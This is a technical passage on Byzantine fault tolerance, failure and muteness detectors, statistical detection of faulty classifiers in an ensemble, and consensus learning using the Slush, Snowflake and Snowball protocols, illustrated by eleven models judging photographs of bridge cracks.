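Signatures do not help here. If C signed both of its messages, the two together would prove that it had contradicted itself, but A and B decide before they can compare them. On a synchronous network they would have time to compare them, so unforgeable signatures remove the need for a two-thirds majority of loyal generals in Lamport and colleagues' setting. Castro and Liskov also assume that attackers cannot forge messages, but their network is asynchronous and they still need more than 3f nodes.

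Suppose there is a fourth model, and each model proceeds after three replies, including its own. A, B and C are honest, with the answers "yes", "no" and "yes", and D is Byzantine. Messages between A and C are slow, so A counts A, B and D, while C counts B, C and D. D sends "no" to A and "yes" to C. If two matching replies out of three were enough, A would decide "no" and C would decide "yes", so the group would split again. If all three replies must match, two honest models cannot decide differently, because any two sets of three share at least two models, and at least one of these is honest and sent the same answer to both sides.

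In this example, neither A nor C has three matching replies, so the group needs further rounds. The fourth node makes safety possible, but it does not by itself produce a decision or make that decision right. Two of the three honest models said "yes", but A saw two votes for "no" because its tally included a false vote and lacked a slow honest one.

Castro and Liskov turned these ideas into working software that keeps copies of a service on several machines. Its safety does not depend on timing. They considered it dangerous to rely on time limits for safety on the internet, because an attacker can delay honest machines past the limit, which is generally easier than taking control of them. The software's liveness depends on timing only weakly, and holds as long as delays do not keep growing faster than time. During an attack that floods the network, the service may stop replying, but it does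 not give wrong replies. With four and seven machines, enough to tolerate one and two Byzantine faults, their file system ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than standard versions without copies.

The limit of f faulty machines is only useful if the machines fail independently. A programming error that affects every copy at once exceeds that limit, so Castro and Liskov recommend running the copies in different places, under different administrators and, where possible, with different software.

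### From silence to suspicion

Most real networks deliver most messages promptly, so a long silence is some evidence of a crash. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), separate gathering this evidence from the protocol that uses it. Each node runs a failure detector, a component that lists the nodes it currently suspects have crashed. The list may be wrong, may change, and may differ between nodes.

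The usual detector relies on heartbeats, short messages that every node sends to all the others at regular intervals to show that it is alive. If node p receives no heartbeat from node q before the timeout, p adds q to its list of suspected nodes. If one arrives later, p removes q from the list and lengthens the timeout for q to make the same mistake less likely.

Heartbeats require many messages in large groups. Eleven models would send 110 of them in every interval, and the number grows with the square of the group's size. In *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors*, Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) look for arrangements that need fewer messages. If the nodes form a ring and test their neighbours, eleven tests per round are enough, but news of a crash may take up to eleven rounds to reach everyone.

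Duarte and colleagues label a node "correct" if it passes a test, which shows that it was alive when it replied, though it may crash a moment later. A node that fails the test may have crashed or may only be slow, so they label it "suspect" rather than "crashed".

Chandra and Toueg judge a detector by its completeness, which is how well it detects crashed nodes, and its accuracy, which is how well it avoids suspecting working ones. Strong completeness means that every working node eventually suspects every crashed node and never stops suspecting it. Weak completeness means that, for each crashed node, at least one working node does so. Strong accuracy means that no node is suspected before it crashes, and weak accuracy means that at least one working node is never suspected. A detector may also satisfy either kind of accuracy only eventually, after a period of mistakes.

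Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a detector can be complete by suspecting every node or accurate by suspecting none. Weak completeness is easy to strengthen by having nodes send each other their lists of suspects. Each node adds the names it receives to its own list and removes any node that sends it a message. Accuracy is harder because a node cannot tell a premature timeout from a justified one.

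Nodes can reach consensus even if their failure detector is often wrong. It is enough that some working node eventually notices each crash, that eventually no node suspects one particular working node, and that a majority of the nodes keep working. The detector may be wrong about all the other working nodes indefinitely. Even this detector cannot exist on a fully asynchronous network, because it would make consensus possible there, which the impossibility theorem rules out. On a real network, the conditions need to hold only long enough for the nodes to reach a decision.

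In the protocol that Chandra and Toueg designed for such detectors, nodes take turns as coordinator. With eleven models, each round has four steps:

1. Every model sends the coordinator its current answer and the number of the round in which it adopted that answer.
2. The coordinator waits for six of these messages, picks an answer with the latest round number and proposes it to everyone.
3. Each model waits until it either receives the proposal or suspects the coordinator. It adopts the proposal and accepts in the first case, and refuses in the second.
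4. The coordinator waits for six replies. If all six are acceptances, it announces the answer as the decision.

If a model wrongly suspects the coordinator, the round may fail and the next coordinator has to try again. Such mistakes can delay a decision, or even prevent one if the detectors are always wrong, but they cannot make two nodes decide differently. Once six models have adopted an answer, every later coordinator that collects six messages receives at least one from those six, and it chooses the same answer because that answer has the latest round number.

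A suspected node in this protocol remains a member. Its messages still count if they arrive in time, and it receives the decision like every other node. Isis, an earlier toolkit for distributed programs, instead forced a wrongly suspected node to crash, which made every suspicion true after the fact. Fauconnier and Guerraoui show that if any number of nodes may crash, the basic agreement problems require perfect detection, with no missed crashes and no false suspicions. This helps explain the appeal of Isis's method. Many reliable systems therefore maintain an official membership list, which imitates a perfect detector by treating any node not on the list as gone.

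### Nodes that are alive but mute

Heartbeats do not reveal a Byzantine node that sends them on schedule but withholds its votes. Even a perfect crash detector would not report such a node, because it has not crashed. Doudou, Garbinato and colleagues (1999) called this a muteness failure and extended the theory of failure detectors to cover it.

Muteness takes more care to define than a crash. *Tolerating Arbitrary Failures With State Machine Replication* (Doudou, Garbinato and Guerraoui, 2005) defines node q as mute to node p, for a particular algorithm, if from some time on p receives none of that algorithm's messages from q. A node can be mute to one neighbour and not to another. A message with the right form counts even if its content is false, so a model that votes wrongly every time is not mute. A muteness detector must meet two conditions like those for a crash detector. Every honest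 node must eventually and permanently suspect all the nodes that are mute to it, and at least one honest node must eventually be free from suspicion by the others.

The detector must also be able to determine when a node ought to send something. The version by Doudou and colleagues is for algorithms that run in rounds, where each node regularly has a turn in which all the others need a message from it. The detector monitors only the nodes whose turn it is. Any message belonging to the algorithm clears its sender of suspicion, but a heartbeat does not. The timeout grows from round to round, and it must eventually exceed the time that honest nodes need to reach the round. This is not guaranteed, because a node that waits longer before suspecting others may reach the next round later, which delays its messages. The proof of correctness assumes that the timeout eventually becomes long enough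 despite these delays.

A receiver can sometimes detect a skipped message without a clock. Suppose messages from one node always arrive in the order it sent them, and each carries its round number. If the message for round 8 arrives and the one for round 7 has not, the receiver knows that the sender skipped round 7. With a timeout, it could only suspect this.

Doudou and colleagues limit the effects of a suspicion. In a group of four with one Byzantine node, the group moves on to the next coordinator only after three nodes report that they suspect the current one or have caught it misbehaving, so the Byzantine node cannot remove an honest coordinator by itself. Suspected nodes also stay in the group. Two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, excluded them, and Doudou and colleagues object that exclusions can undermine the bound on faults. For example, a group of eleven nodes can tolerate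 three Byzantine ones. If it wrongly excludes two honest nodes for being slow, the remaining nine still include three Byzantine nodes but can tolerate only two. An attacker could cause this just by slowing down the honest nodes' connections.

### When a missing message becomes a vote

On a synchronous network, a group can count silence as well as wrong answers, because it can detect a missing message and put a fixed value in its place. Lamport and colleagues' algorithm for unsigned messages does this, using "retreat" as the default.

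With four generals, one of whom may be a traitor, the algorithm has two rounds. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, and each lieutenant passes on what he received to the other two. Each then has three values and follows the majority. Suppose a traitorous commander sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 2 and nothing to Lieutenant 3. Lieutenant 3 records the missing order as "retreat" and reports that to the others. All three lieutenants now have two attacks and one retreat, so they all attack. If the commander sends "attack" only to Lieutenant 1, the two missing orders count as retreats, so all three lieutenants retreat even though "attack" was the only order sent.

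To hold a vote, every node takes a turn as commander and sends out its own answer. All honest nodes end up with the same list of votes, with the default filled in for each missing vote. The default ensures that the group agrees, but it can also determine the result. Suppose five of the eleven models vote "yes", four vote "no" and two are silent. If the default is "no", every honest model counts six to five for "no". Without the two silent models, "yes" would have won five to four.

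A group could avoid this bias by using "missing" as the default. Its members would treat "missing" as an ordinary value while relaying messages and drop it only from the final count, so all honest models would leave out the same votes. The order matters, since algorithm Z went wrong by discarding its error marks during the relaying.

Knowing the limit on delays also changes how many crashes a protocol can tolerate. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer explain in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988) that protocols can tolerate any number of crashes if message delays and differences in processor speed have limits that everyone knows in advance. The requirement that n exceed 2f therefore comes from not knowing how long to wait.

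Synchronous protocols can require many messages, waits that grow with each relay, and synchronised clocks. With unsigned messages and three possible traitors among eleven nodes, Lamport and colleagues' algorithm takes four rounds, and the last round alone may require 5,040 messages for each commander, or 55,440 if all eleven nodes vote. In the version with signatures, a node must allow k times the sum of the maximum delay and the maximum clock difference for a message that carries k signatures. If the delay is at most 200 milliseconds and the clocks differ by at most 10, a message with four signatures may take 840 milliseconds. Lamport and colleagues report that without synchronised clocks, or some equivalent, no algorithm can solve the problem if messages may also arrive arbitrarily quickly, even if the traitors only fail to send messages.

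Lamport later recalled that *Using Time Instead of Timeout for Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* came from his realisation that, with synchronised clocks, the absence of a message can carry information. The eleven models could therefore send fewer messages under a rule that each sends one only if it detects a crack, and that silence at the deadline means "no". But a crashed model would then be counted as answering "no" for every photograph, and the others could not distinguish it from a working model that had found nothing.

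## Why can a single wrong answer not be recognised as a fault?

One of the eleven models sends "no" to all the others, although the photograph shows a crack. Its message arrives on time, has the right format and is the same for every receiver. The model may have learned from too few examples of cracks, its copy of the photograph may be damaged, or an attacker may have replaced it with a program that always gives the wrong label. The other ten models receive the same message in all three cases, so they cannot use it to identify the cause.

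### Bad inputs and breaches of protocol

A voting protocol governs what a node does with its prediction, but not what the prediction should be. A node breaches the protocol if it sends two different votes for the same photograph, but if it sends the same false vote to everyone, it is following the protocol with a bad input.

*The Fault Detection Problem*, by Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, gives each node a "terminal", which stands for any local source of information that other nodes cannot observe. An algorithm determines which messages the node sends in response to its terminal and the messages it receives. Observers know the messages but not what the terminal supplied, so they can only check whether some possible input would explain the node's messages. For example, a prediction of "no" from the terminal would explain a vote of "no".

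In one of their examples, nodes F and H each send a number from 1 to 10 to node D, which adds the two and sends the sum to node K. If K receives 23, at least one of the other three must be faulty, because the sum cannot exceed 20. K cannot determine which one, since D may have added wrongly or F or H may have sent too large a number. If K receives 15 when the sum should have been 12, it cannot detect the error, because 15 is a possible sum. D could attach the two numbers, signed by F and H, to its result, which would let K check the addition, but K still could not check whether F's number was the one on F's terminal.

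Haeberlen and Kuznetsov prove that no method can detect a fault when a fault-free run would have looked the same to the observers. A detector would have identical information in both runs, but would have to accuse a node in the faulty run and none in the fault-free one.

*GeoShield* (2025), which detects Byzantine faults in control systems spread over several regions, counts a node as correct if its visible behaviour fits its function. The paper notes that only a trusted mechanism inside a compromised node could expose one that pretends to be correct, but considers such a node harmless because it does what a correct node would do. This reasoning does not carry over to an ensemble, where a false "no" may keep the group from reaching the right answer even if an honest model could also have sent it.

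### Detectable and non-detectable faults

The distinction between detectable and non-detectable Byzantine faults comes from *Byzantine Fault Detectors for Solving Consensus* (Kihlstrom, Moser and Melliar-Smith, 2003). *Byzantine Failure Detection for Dynamic Distributed Systems* (de Lima, Greve and colleagues, 2010) describes a fault as detectable if the node's external behaviour provides evidence of it. Detectable faults are either omissions or commission faults. In a commission fault, a node sends conflicting messages to different nodes or sends a message that the algorithm does not allow. Of the eleven models, the silent one commits an omission fault and the two-faced one a commission fault. If the model that votes "no" is faulty at all, its fault is non-detectable.

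To detect commission faults, honest nodes need a consistent record of what each node sent, which signatures can provide, and a way to check whether each message fits the algorithm. De Lima and colleagues explain that nodes can attach certificates to their messages to allow this check. For example, a model that reports six votes for "yes" could attach the six signed votes. A first prediction has no such certificate, because it does not depend on any earlier message.

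If the two-faced model signs its votes, the contradictory messages prove that it is faulty, whether or not the bridge has a crack. *Basilic* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) calls two messages conflicting if an honest node could have sent either one but never both, and if sending them to different nodes could help to cause a disagreement. One of these messages alone does not prove a fault, because an honest node could have sent it. The signed pair is a "proof of fraud" that any node can check without knowing the rest of the run, and the protocol uses it to exclude the sender.

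Silence is harder to establish than a contradiction on an asynchronous network, because a missing message may still arrive. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov calculated how many messages the correct nodes must send, in the worst case, for each message of the original algorithm. If at most f nodes are faulty, the minimum is f + 2 for detecting commission faults and 3f + 4 for detecting omissions. With up to three faulty nodes among eleven, these minimums are 5 and 13 messages, but no number of extra messages would expose a false prediction.

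### What validity promises

Validity, one of the conditions for consensus, concerns the inputs. If all honest nodes propose the same value, the group cannot decide on any other. *Predictions Can Only Help! Communication Efficient Byzantine Agreement with Predictions* (Dufay and Dzulfikar, 2026) calls this condition strong unanimity. *Resilient Byzantine Agreement with Predictions* (Dallot, Melnyk and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the decision to be the input of some honest node.

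Strong unanimity and Dallot and colleagues' condition are equivalent when there are only two labels. If no honest model proposed "yes", all the honest models proposed "no", so both conditions rule out "yes". But suppose there are three labels, and five honest models propose "crack", five other honest models propose "stain" and a faulty one proposes "shadow". Strong unanimity allows the group to decide on "shadow" because the honest models disagreed, but Dallot and colleagues' condition rules it out because no honest model proposed it.

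Neither condition requires the decision to be true. Validity excludes trivial protocols, such as one in which every node decides "no" whatever the inputs, but it allows either answer whenever honest members disagree. Ten honest models with an accuracy of 0.7 are rarely unanimous. If eight of them answer "yes" and two answer "no", the group may decide "no" without breaking any of the conditions for consensus.

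Validity can require a wrong decision. If a shadow hides the crack from all ten honest models, the group must decide "no", even if the faulty eleventh model sends "yes". A consensus protocol has access only to the nodes' answers, not to the bridge, so it can guarantee that honest nodes agree, but not that their answer is right.

### What repetition changes

A group that excluded every model in the minority would often exclude honest ones. If all eleven models are honest and have an accuracy of 0.7, about three of them disagree with the majority on an average photograph, and the group could exclude all three after the first vote.

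Repeated answers are more informative than a single one, especially if the server knows the right answers. Suppose it knows that one of the eleven models always votes wrongly, but not which, and that the others have an accuracy of 0.7. The server tests one model on a series of photographs. Before the test, the chance that this model is the bad one is 9%. One wrong answer raises it to 25%, and five in a row raise it to 98%. A single right answer clears the model. Five wrong answers are still not proof, because an honest model with this accuracy would give five in a row in about one in 400 such runs. An attacker who recognised the test photographs could also answer those correctly and lie about the rest.

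Without known answers, the server can only compare the models with each other. Counting each model's "yes" votes may not help. If half the photographs show cracks, a model whose votes a faulty line reverses still says "yes" half the time. Shicht and Cassuto therefore look at disagreements between classifiers. Their simplest detector, which flags the classifier that disagrees most often with the majority of the others, is "blind", meaning that it needs no earlier information about the classifiers. If a classifier normally disagrees with that majority on a share p of the inputs, and its outputs now flip with probability ε, the share becomes

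$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon$$

For eleven independent models with an accuracy of 0.7, p is 0.34. If one model's votes all arrive reversed, it should disagree with the majority of the others on about 132 of 200 photographs, compared with about 72 for each honest model. Each count typically varies by about 7 by chance, so the faulty model stands out clearly.

If only a fifth of its votes flip, the expected counts are 81 and 69. One of the ten honest models will often have the highest count by chance, and the server will then remove the wrong model. Larger batches help because the gap grows in proportion to the number of photographs, while the chance variation grows only with its square root. With 2,000 photographs, the gap would widen from 12 to 120 and the variation would rise only to about 21.

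Shicht and Cassuto calculated the blind detector's chance of success for ensembles of four, six and ten classifiers, each with an accuracy of 0.7, and batches of 200. With a flipping rate near zero, the detector does no better than picking a classifier at random. Its chance of success rises with the flipping rate, and at higher rates it also rises with ensemble size.

The blind detector can fail when honest models differ in quality. Suppose ten models have an accuracy of 0.9 and an eleventh has an accuracy of 0.6. If a fault flips a fifth of one good model's votes, that model disagrees with the majority of the others on about 26% of photographs. The weak but honest model disagrees on about 40%, so the detector flags the honest model instead.

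Shicht and Cassuto's two "informed" detectors avoid this mistake by using records of how often each pair of classifiers agrees when both work properly. Two independent models with an accuracy of 0.7 agree on 58% of photographs, because they are both right on 49% and both wrong on 9%. If a fifth of one model's votes flip, agreement falls to 54.8%. The first informed detector converts this drop into an estimate of the flipping rate:

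$$\frac{\text{normal agreement}-\text{observed agreement}}{2\times\text{normal agreement}-1}=\frac{0.58-0.548}{0.16}=0.2$$

The method averages the estimates over all of a model's pairs and flags the model with the highest average. The faulty model's average should be 0.2, because the drop affects all ten of its pairs. An honest model's average should be 0.02, because only one of its ten pairs includes the faulty model.

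The second informed detector can also report that no classifier is faulty. It finds the statistics that best fit the batch and calculates how much better they fit each classifier's outputs than the recorded statistics do. It flags the classifier with the largest difference only if that difference exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold misses fewer faulty classifiers but flags more sound ones. Shicht and Cassuto simulated this detector with five classifiers of accuracy 0.8 and batches of 500 and 1,000, but plotted only the missed faults, not the sound classifiers wrongly flagged. Their experiment with neural networks and handwritten digits used only the blind detector. They averaged its results over 50 separately trained ensembles, with 10,000 batches for each combination of batch size and flipping rate.

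### When the majority is wrong

Shicht and Cassuto's analysis assumes that at most one classifier is faulty and that, for a given true label, the classifiers make their errors independently. A blind detector also needs a majority that is usually right. If the majority of the other models is right with probability q, and a model with accuracy a makes its errors independently of them, the model disagrees with that majority with probability

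$$a(1-q)+(1-a)q$$

More accurate models disagree less often when q is above one half. Below that, they disagree more often, and the detector ranks the models backwards.

Correlated errors can cause this without any malice. Suppose ten models were trained on the same collection of photographs, which contained no hairline cracks, and an eleventh was trained on a different collection. In a batch of 200 photographs, 60 show hairline cracks, and the ten models miss all of them. On the other 140, all eleven models are right 90% of the time, and the eleventh is also right on 90% of the hairline cracks. Each of the ten disagrees with the majority of the others about 14 times, and the eleventh does so about 68 times. The blind detector therefore flags the eleventh model, although its accuracy is 90% and that of the others is 63%. A larger batch would only make the detector flag it more consistently.

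Several malicious models can produce the same reversal. If six of the eleven always vote wrongly and the five honest ones have an accuracy of 0.7, each honest model disagrees with the majority of the others on 70% of photographs, and each malicious one on about 8%. A single attacker can also hide by giving wrong answers only some of the time. A model that could be right on 90% of photographs but gives the wrong label on a random fifth of them is still right on 72%, slightly more than an honest model's 70%.

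Informed detectors depend less on the current majority, but they need reliable records of how often each model agrees with the others. If a model was already malicious when the server made those records, its false answers are treated as normal. A change in the photographs, such as a week of fog, can alter how often honest models agree and make some of them look faulty. Some training systems check more directly by repeating a computation on the same data, but repeating an honest model's wrong prediction only reproduces the mistake.

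### The cost of acting on suspicion

A detector may flag honest nodes and miss corrupted ones. Malkhi and Reiter (1997), in *Unreliable intrusion detection in distributed computations*, showed that consensus is still possible with detectors that make both kinds of error, if the detectors meet certain conditions. Dallot and colleagues calculated how much a group gains from relying on correct suspicions and loses from relying on wrong ones.

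In the main setting, the network is synchronous and every node receives the same list of nodes that a monitoring system predicts to be honest. The designer chooses α, the share of faulty nodes that the protocol should tolerate when the list is correct. The nodes on the list form an active group. If the group is too small, the protocol adds more nodes in a fixed order. The active nodes then run an ordinary Byzantine agreement protocol, and the other nodes adopt the result.

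With 100 nodes, no signatures and an α of 0.8, the active group must have at least 29 members. If 80 nodes are faulty and the list correctly names the 20 honest ones, the protocol adds nine nodes, all of them faulty. Nine is less than a third of 29, so the active group can still reach agreement. But if the list is wrong, all the faulty nodes may be in the active group, and even ten would be too many in a group of 29.

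| Use of predictions among 100 nodes | Faulty nodes tolerated without signatures | Faulty nodes tolerated with signatures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 49 |
| α = 0.8, list completely correct | 80 | 80 |
| α = 0.8, list arbitrarily wrong | 9 | 19 |

Between these extremes, the tolerance falls gradually as the list contains more errors, which are honest nodes missing from it or faulty nodes on it. Without signatures, each of the first 19 errors reduces the guaranteed tolerance by one node, and each later error reduces it by two until the tolerance reaches nine. The protocol guarantees a higher tolerance than an ordinary one as long as the list has fewer than 33 errors.

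Dallot and colleagues prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. Without signatures, no protocol that tolerates 80 faulty nodes when its list is correct can also guarantee to tolerate ten whatever list it is given. The group cannot keep an ordinary protocol as a backup either, because the nodes cannot detect that the first protocol has failed.

The trade-off is worse if each node receives its own list. Suppose a protocol can tolerate half the nodes being faulty when the lists are good, and the nodes are divided into halves A and B. If A is honest and proposes "no", while B is faulty but acts like honest nodes proposing "yes", some set of lists must lead A to decide "no". With the roles reversed, another set must lead B to decide "yes". Now suppose all the nodes are honest, A proposes "no" and B proposes "yes". If A gets its lists from the first case and B gets its lists from the second, each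 half receives the same information as before. A therefore decides "no" and B decides "yes", even though no node is faulty.

Predictions are less risky when the group uses them only to save time. Dufay and Dzulfikar keep the usual limits on faulty nodes, which are fewer than a third without signatures and slightly less than half with them. Each node receives its own prediction about every other node. If f of the n nodes are faulty and the honest nodes' predictions contain B errors in total, the number of rounds grows in proportion to B/n or f, whichever is smaller. With 100 nodes, 30 of them faulty, and 200 errors, B/n is 2. If the predictions are very poor, the protocol takes about as long as one that doesn't use them.

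When an ensemble excludes nodes from its decision, it also loses their predictions, and measures of fault tolerance do not count this loss. If all 100 nodes are honest but the list names only 20, the active group in Dallot and colleagues' protocol has 29 members, and the predictions of the other 71 do not affect the result. The protocol still satisfies validity, because the decision is the input of an honest node.

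## How does consensus learning model nodes that lie and nodes that drop out?

Consensus learning, which Magureanu and Usher proposed in February 2024, gives honest models a chance to correct a wrong answer instead of excluding the models that gave it. In the individual learning phase, each participant trains its own model on its own data and makes a first prediction for every new input. In the communication phase that follows, the participants use a consensus protocol to share their predictions, but never their data or the details of their models.

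The eleven models would therefore classify the photograph separately and then poll each other, ideally until all the honest ones gave the same answer. Magureanu and Usher do not require this agreement in general, because participants without a central server may end up with different answers, but they assume it in their analysis.

They leave the choice of protocol open and analyse only Slush in detail. Slush is the simplest of the Snow protocols, which Team Rocket, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable and Probabilistic Leaderless BFT Consensus through Metastability*, designed as the basis for a payment system called Avalanche. ("BFT" stands for "Byzantine fault tolerant", and Team Rocket is a pseudonym.)

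### How Slush works

The Snow papers call the two possible answers red and blue, and Magureanu and Usher use blue for the right label. For the photograph of the crack, blue is "yes" and red is "no". Each node follows the same steps:

1. It picks k other nodes at random and sends them a query with its current answer.
2. Each of them replies with its own current answer.
3. If at least α of the replies give the same answer, the node adopts that answer. Otherwise it keeps the one it has.
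4. It repeats this for m rounds and then decides on whatever answer it holds.

The threshold α must be more than half of k, so that only one answer can reach it in a single poll. With k = 10 and α = 7, a node that holds "no" switches if it receives seven "yes" replies and keeps its answer if it receives six.

In the original protocol, a node may start without an answer and adopt the one in the first query it receives. Magureanu and Usher give every node an answer from the start, so only the replies a node receives, and not the queries, can change its answer.

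Slush magnifies small leads. If "yes" is slightly ahead, more polls reach the threshold for "yes" than for "no", which increases the lead and makes the next polls more lopsided. An even split does not last, because random differences between samples soon put one answer ahead. Amores-Sesar, Cachin and Schneider (2024) showed in *An Analysis of Avalanche Consensus* that with the lowest possible threshold, the number of rounds needed for near-unanimity grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. Magureanu and Usher cite this analysis but give a much larger figure, proportional to n log k.

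Sampling saves messages mainly in very large groups, because each node sends only k queries per round however many nodes there are. In one set of simulations, Magureanu and Usher used 101 models, k = 10 and 50 rounds, which takes about 101,000 queries and replies for each input. Sending every model's vote to every other model once would take 10,100 messages, but one such exchange would not guarantee agreement if some models lied.

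### Births and deaths

Magureanu and Usher model Slush as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current state. Here the state is b, the number of nodes that hold "yes". It changes by one at a time, whenever a poll makes a node switch. The analysis needs the probability that a random sample of k nodes contains at least α that hold "yes":

$$H(n,b,k,\alpha)=\sum_{j=\alpha}^{k}\frac{\binom{b}{j}\binom{n-b}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

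For simplicity, the formula draws the sample from all n nodes, including the one that sends the poll. A "birth" is a switch from "no" to "yes", and a "death" is the reverse. Their rates are

$$\lambda_b=(n-b)\,H(n,b,k,\alpha),\qquad \mu_b=b\,H(n,n-b,k,\alpha)$$

Each rate is the number of nodes that could switch, multiplied by the chance that a poll makes one of them do so.

Suppose the eleven models poll three at a time and need two matching replies, and that eight hold "yes" and three hold "no". A sample has a "yes" majority 84.8% of the time and a "no" majority 15.2% of the time. The birth rate is 3 × 0.848 = 2.55 and the death rate is 8 × 0.152 = 1.21, so there is a 68% chance that the next switch is towards "yes". The process stops only when all nodes hold the same answer.

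Magureanu and Usher then add malicious nodes. They define a perfectly malicious participant as one that knows the right label with certainty and always replies with the wrong one. If f of the n nodes do this, only c = n − f honest nodes can switch. The state b now counts the honest nodes that hold "yes", and the rates become

$$\lambda_b=(c-b)\,H(n,b,k,\alpha),\qquad \mu_b=b\,H(n,n-b,k,\alpha)$$

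Malicious nodes still appear in samples as "no", but polling never changes their answer. If one of the three "no" models is perfectly malicious, only two can switch to "yes", and the birth rate falls to 1.70. The death rate is still 1.21, so the next switch is towards "yes" only 58% of the time.

The analysis also requires f to be less than α. Otherwise, malicious replies alone could reach the threshold for "no" in a poll, even after every honest node had adopted "yes". With two malicious models among the eleven, this would happen in 5.5% of polls. Honest nodes could therefore return to "no" after agreeing on "yes". Because unanimity on "no" would be permanent, the group would always end there if the number of rounds were unlimited.

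With 101 nodes and α = 7, this condition limits the analysis to six malicious nodes. A seventh would make little practical difference, because a sample of ten nodes would include all seven only about seven times in a billion. Magureanu and Usher acknowledge that such events are extremely unlikely in a protocol with a limited number of rounds, and suggest setting the death rate to zero once all the honest nodes agree.

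### Nodes that drop out

A faulty participant takes no part in the communication phase. Magureanu and Usher call it perfectly faulty if its first answer is also wrong. They have in mind a node with a broken connection, which can send at most one query and receives no responses. Without responses it can never reach the threshold, so it keeps its first answer. If its incoming connection is broken, it also never receives or answers other nodes' queries. Its single query has no effect because the nodes that receive it already have answers. The node has therefore dropped out, although it may still be running.

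In the table, eight honest models start with "yes", two honest models start with "no", and the eleventh model's first answer is "no". The last column gives the probability that all the honest models taking part end on "yes" if they keep polling each other until they agree.

| The eleventh model | Its replies to polls | Next switch is towards "yes" | All end on "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but wrong | Its current answer, which may change | 68% | 92% |
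| Perfectly malicious | Always "no" | 58% | 81% |
| Perfectly faulty | None | 80% | 98% |

The right answer does best if the eleventh model drops out, because its wrong answer no longer influences the other nodes. A malicious model that keeps replying does the most harm. A faulty model stays in the pool in the calculation, so other nodes still waste some queries on it.

Magureanu and Usher suggest thinking of a perfectly faulty participant as a model with an accuracy of zero, and stress that it is not trying to stall the system. In their account, it causes harm through its wrong first answer, which matters in a central vote, rather than through a strategy during the communication phase.

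Magureanu and Usher expect the communication phase to reveal faulty participants, but Slush has no step for recording silent nodes or reporting them to others, so each node learns only about the peers it polls. If a node polls k = 10 of its 100 peers each round, it has a 10% chance of polling a particular silent peer in any round and a 99.5% chance of doing so at least once in 50 rounds. The birth and death rates in Magureanu and Usher's analysis have no term for silent peers, so the analysis in effect assumes that these peers have already left the pool.

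### Silence inside a sample

If silent nodes stay in the pool, they can make polls fail even when all the other nodes agree. Suppose 20 of 101 nodes are silent. A working node then has 100 peers, of which 80 reply. With k = 10 and α = 7, its poll fails if four or more of the 10 peers it samples are silent. The probability of this is 1 − H(100, 80, 10, 7), or about 11%.

The next table gives the share of polls that fail for other thresholds and numbers of silent peers, assuming that every node that replies gives the same answer.

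| Silent peers out of 100 | α = 6 | α = 7 | α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 11% | 32% |
| 30 | 14% | 35% | 63% |

A high threshold makes a group more vulnerable to silence, including in a variant that Magureanu and Usher tested, where more accurate models use higher thresholds. With k = 10, a model with an accuracy of 0.8 needs at least eight matching replies. If 20 of its peers are silent, it gets fewer than eight in about a third of its polls even when all the other peers agree, so it keeps its first answer for longer.

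Nodes also need a timeout. With 20 silent peers, only 9.5% of samples consist entirely of peers that reply, so a node that insisted on all ten replies would soon be stuck waiting forever. Protocols that query everybody can wait for n − f replies instead, but a node that samples only ten peers can't count on any minimum number of replies, because all ten may be among the 20 silent ones. Team Rocket and colleagues therefore rely on timeouts, which is why they describe their protocols as synchronous.

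*Frosty* (Buchwald, Buttolph and colleagues, 2024) specifies the timing for a later member of the Snow family. If a message takes at most Δ to arrive, each round lasts 2Δ, half for the queries and half for the replies. A node records a missing reply as blank, which counts for neither answer. Because the threshold stays the same, a blank makes it harder to reach, as a missing vote did when the server required six votes out of eleven.

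Nodes can avoid most of the harm from silent peers by replacing them. Team Rocket and colleagues mention code in Avalanche that selects additional peers when some do not respond. With enough replacements, polls no longer fail because of silence, though a node may still have to wait for the first timeout. Avalanche also ends a poll as soon as the node receives α matching replies. In the example with 20 silent peers and a threshold of seven, a node could finish 89% of its polls without waiting for a timeout.

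In Slush, a failed poll does little harm because the node keeps its answer and polls again in the next round. A malicious node can do more harm by replying than by staying silent.

### Stalling by supporting the minority

An attacker that wants to stall the group supports whichever answer is behind, unlike a perfectly malicious node. In a group of 101 honest nodes with k = 10 and α = 7, a lead of 51 to 50 for "yes" gives a birth rate of 8.4 and a death rate of 7.7, so the lead tends to grow. If six of the 101 nodes are these attackers and the 95 honest nodes are split 51 to 44, the birth rate is 7.4 and the death rate is 7.7, so the group tends to move back towards an even split. If the honest nodes are split 52 to 43, the rates are 7.9 and 7.1, and the lead tends to grow despite the attackers.

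Six attackers can therefore undo small leads, but chance soon produces leads too large for them to undo. To keep the group balanced for long, attackers have to cancel out these random swings, whose typical size grows with the square root of the number of nodes. The share of attackers needed therefore falls as the group grows, since the square root of 100 is 10% of 100, while that of 10,000 is only 1%. Amores-Sesar and colleagues showed that Slush still approaches unanimity quickly when an attacker can change the answers of up to about √n of the n nodes in each round. According to Team Rocket and colleagues, the worst-case number of rounds grows much faster beyond that number.

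Nodes in Slush always decide, because they stop after m rounds. If attackers have kept the group balanced until then, about half of the honest nodes decide "yes" and the rest "no", which is a safety failure. Team Rocket and colleagues therefore describe Slush as tolerant of crash faults only, and use it as a starting point for two protocols meant to withstand Byzantine faults.

### Snowflake and Snowball

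Snowflake replaces the fixed last round with a counter. Each node counts how many polls in a row have reached the threshold for its current answer. The counter returns to zero if a poll fails, and the count restarts if the node switches answers. The node settles on its current answer once the counter reaches a set number, β. A long run of successes is unlikely while the group is divided, so it is good evidence that nearly everyone agrees.

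In Snowball, each node also keeps a running total of successful polls for each answer and switches only when the other answer's total exceeds the total for its current answer. A few unusual samples are then less likely to make it switch. Team Rocket and colleagues introduced this to improve security, but Amores-Sesar and colleagues found that it does not speed up agreement. Only nodes whose two totals are equal can switch in the next round, so the expected progress per round is never higher than in Slush.

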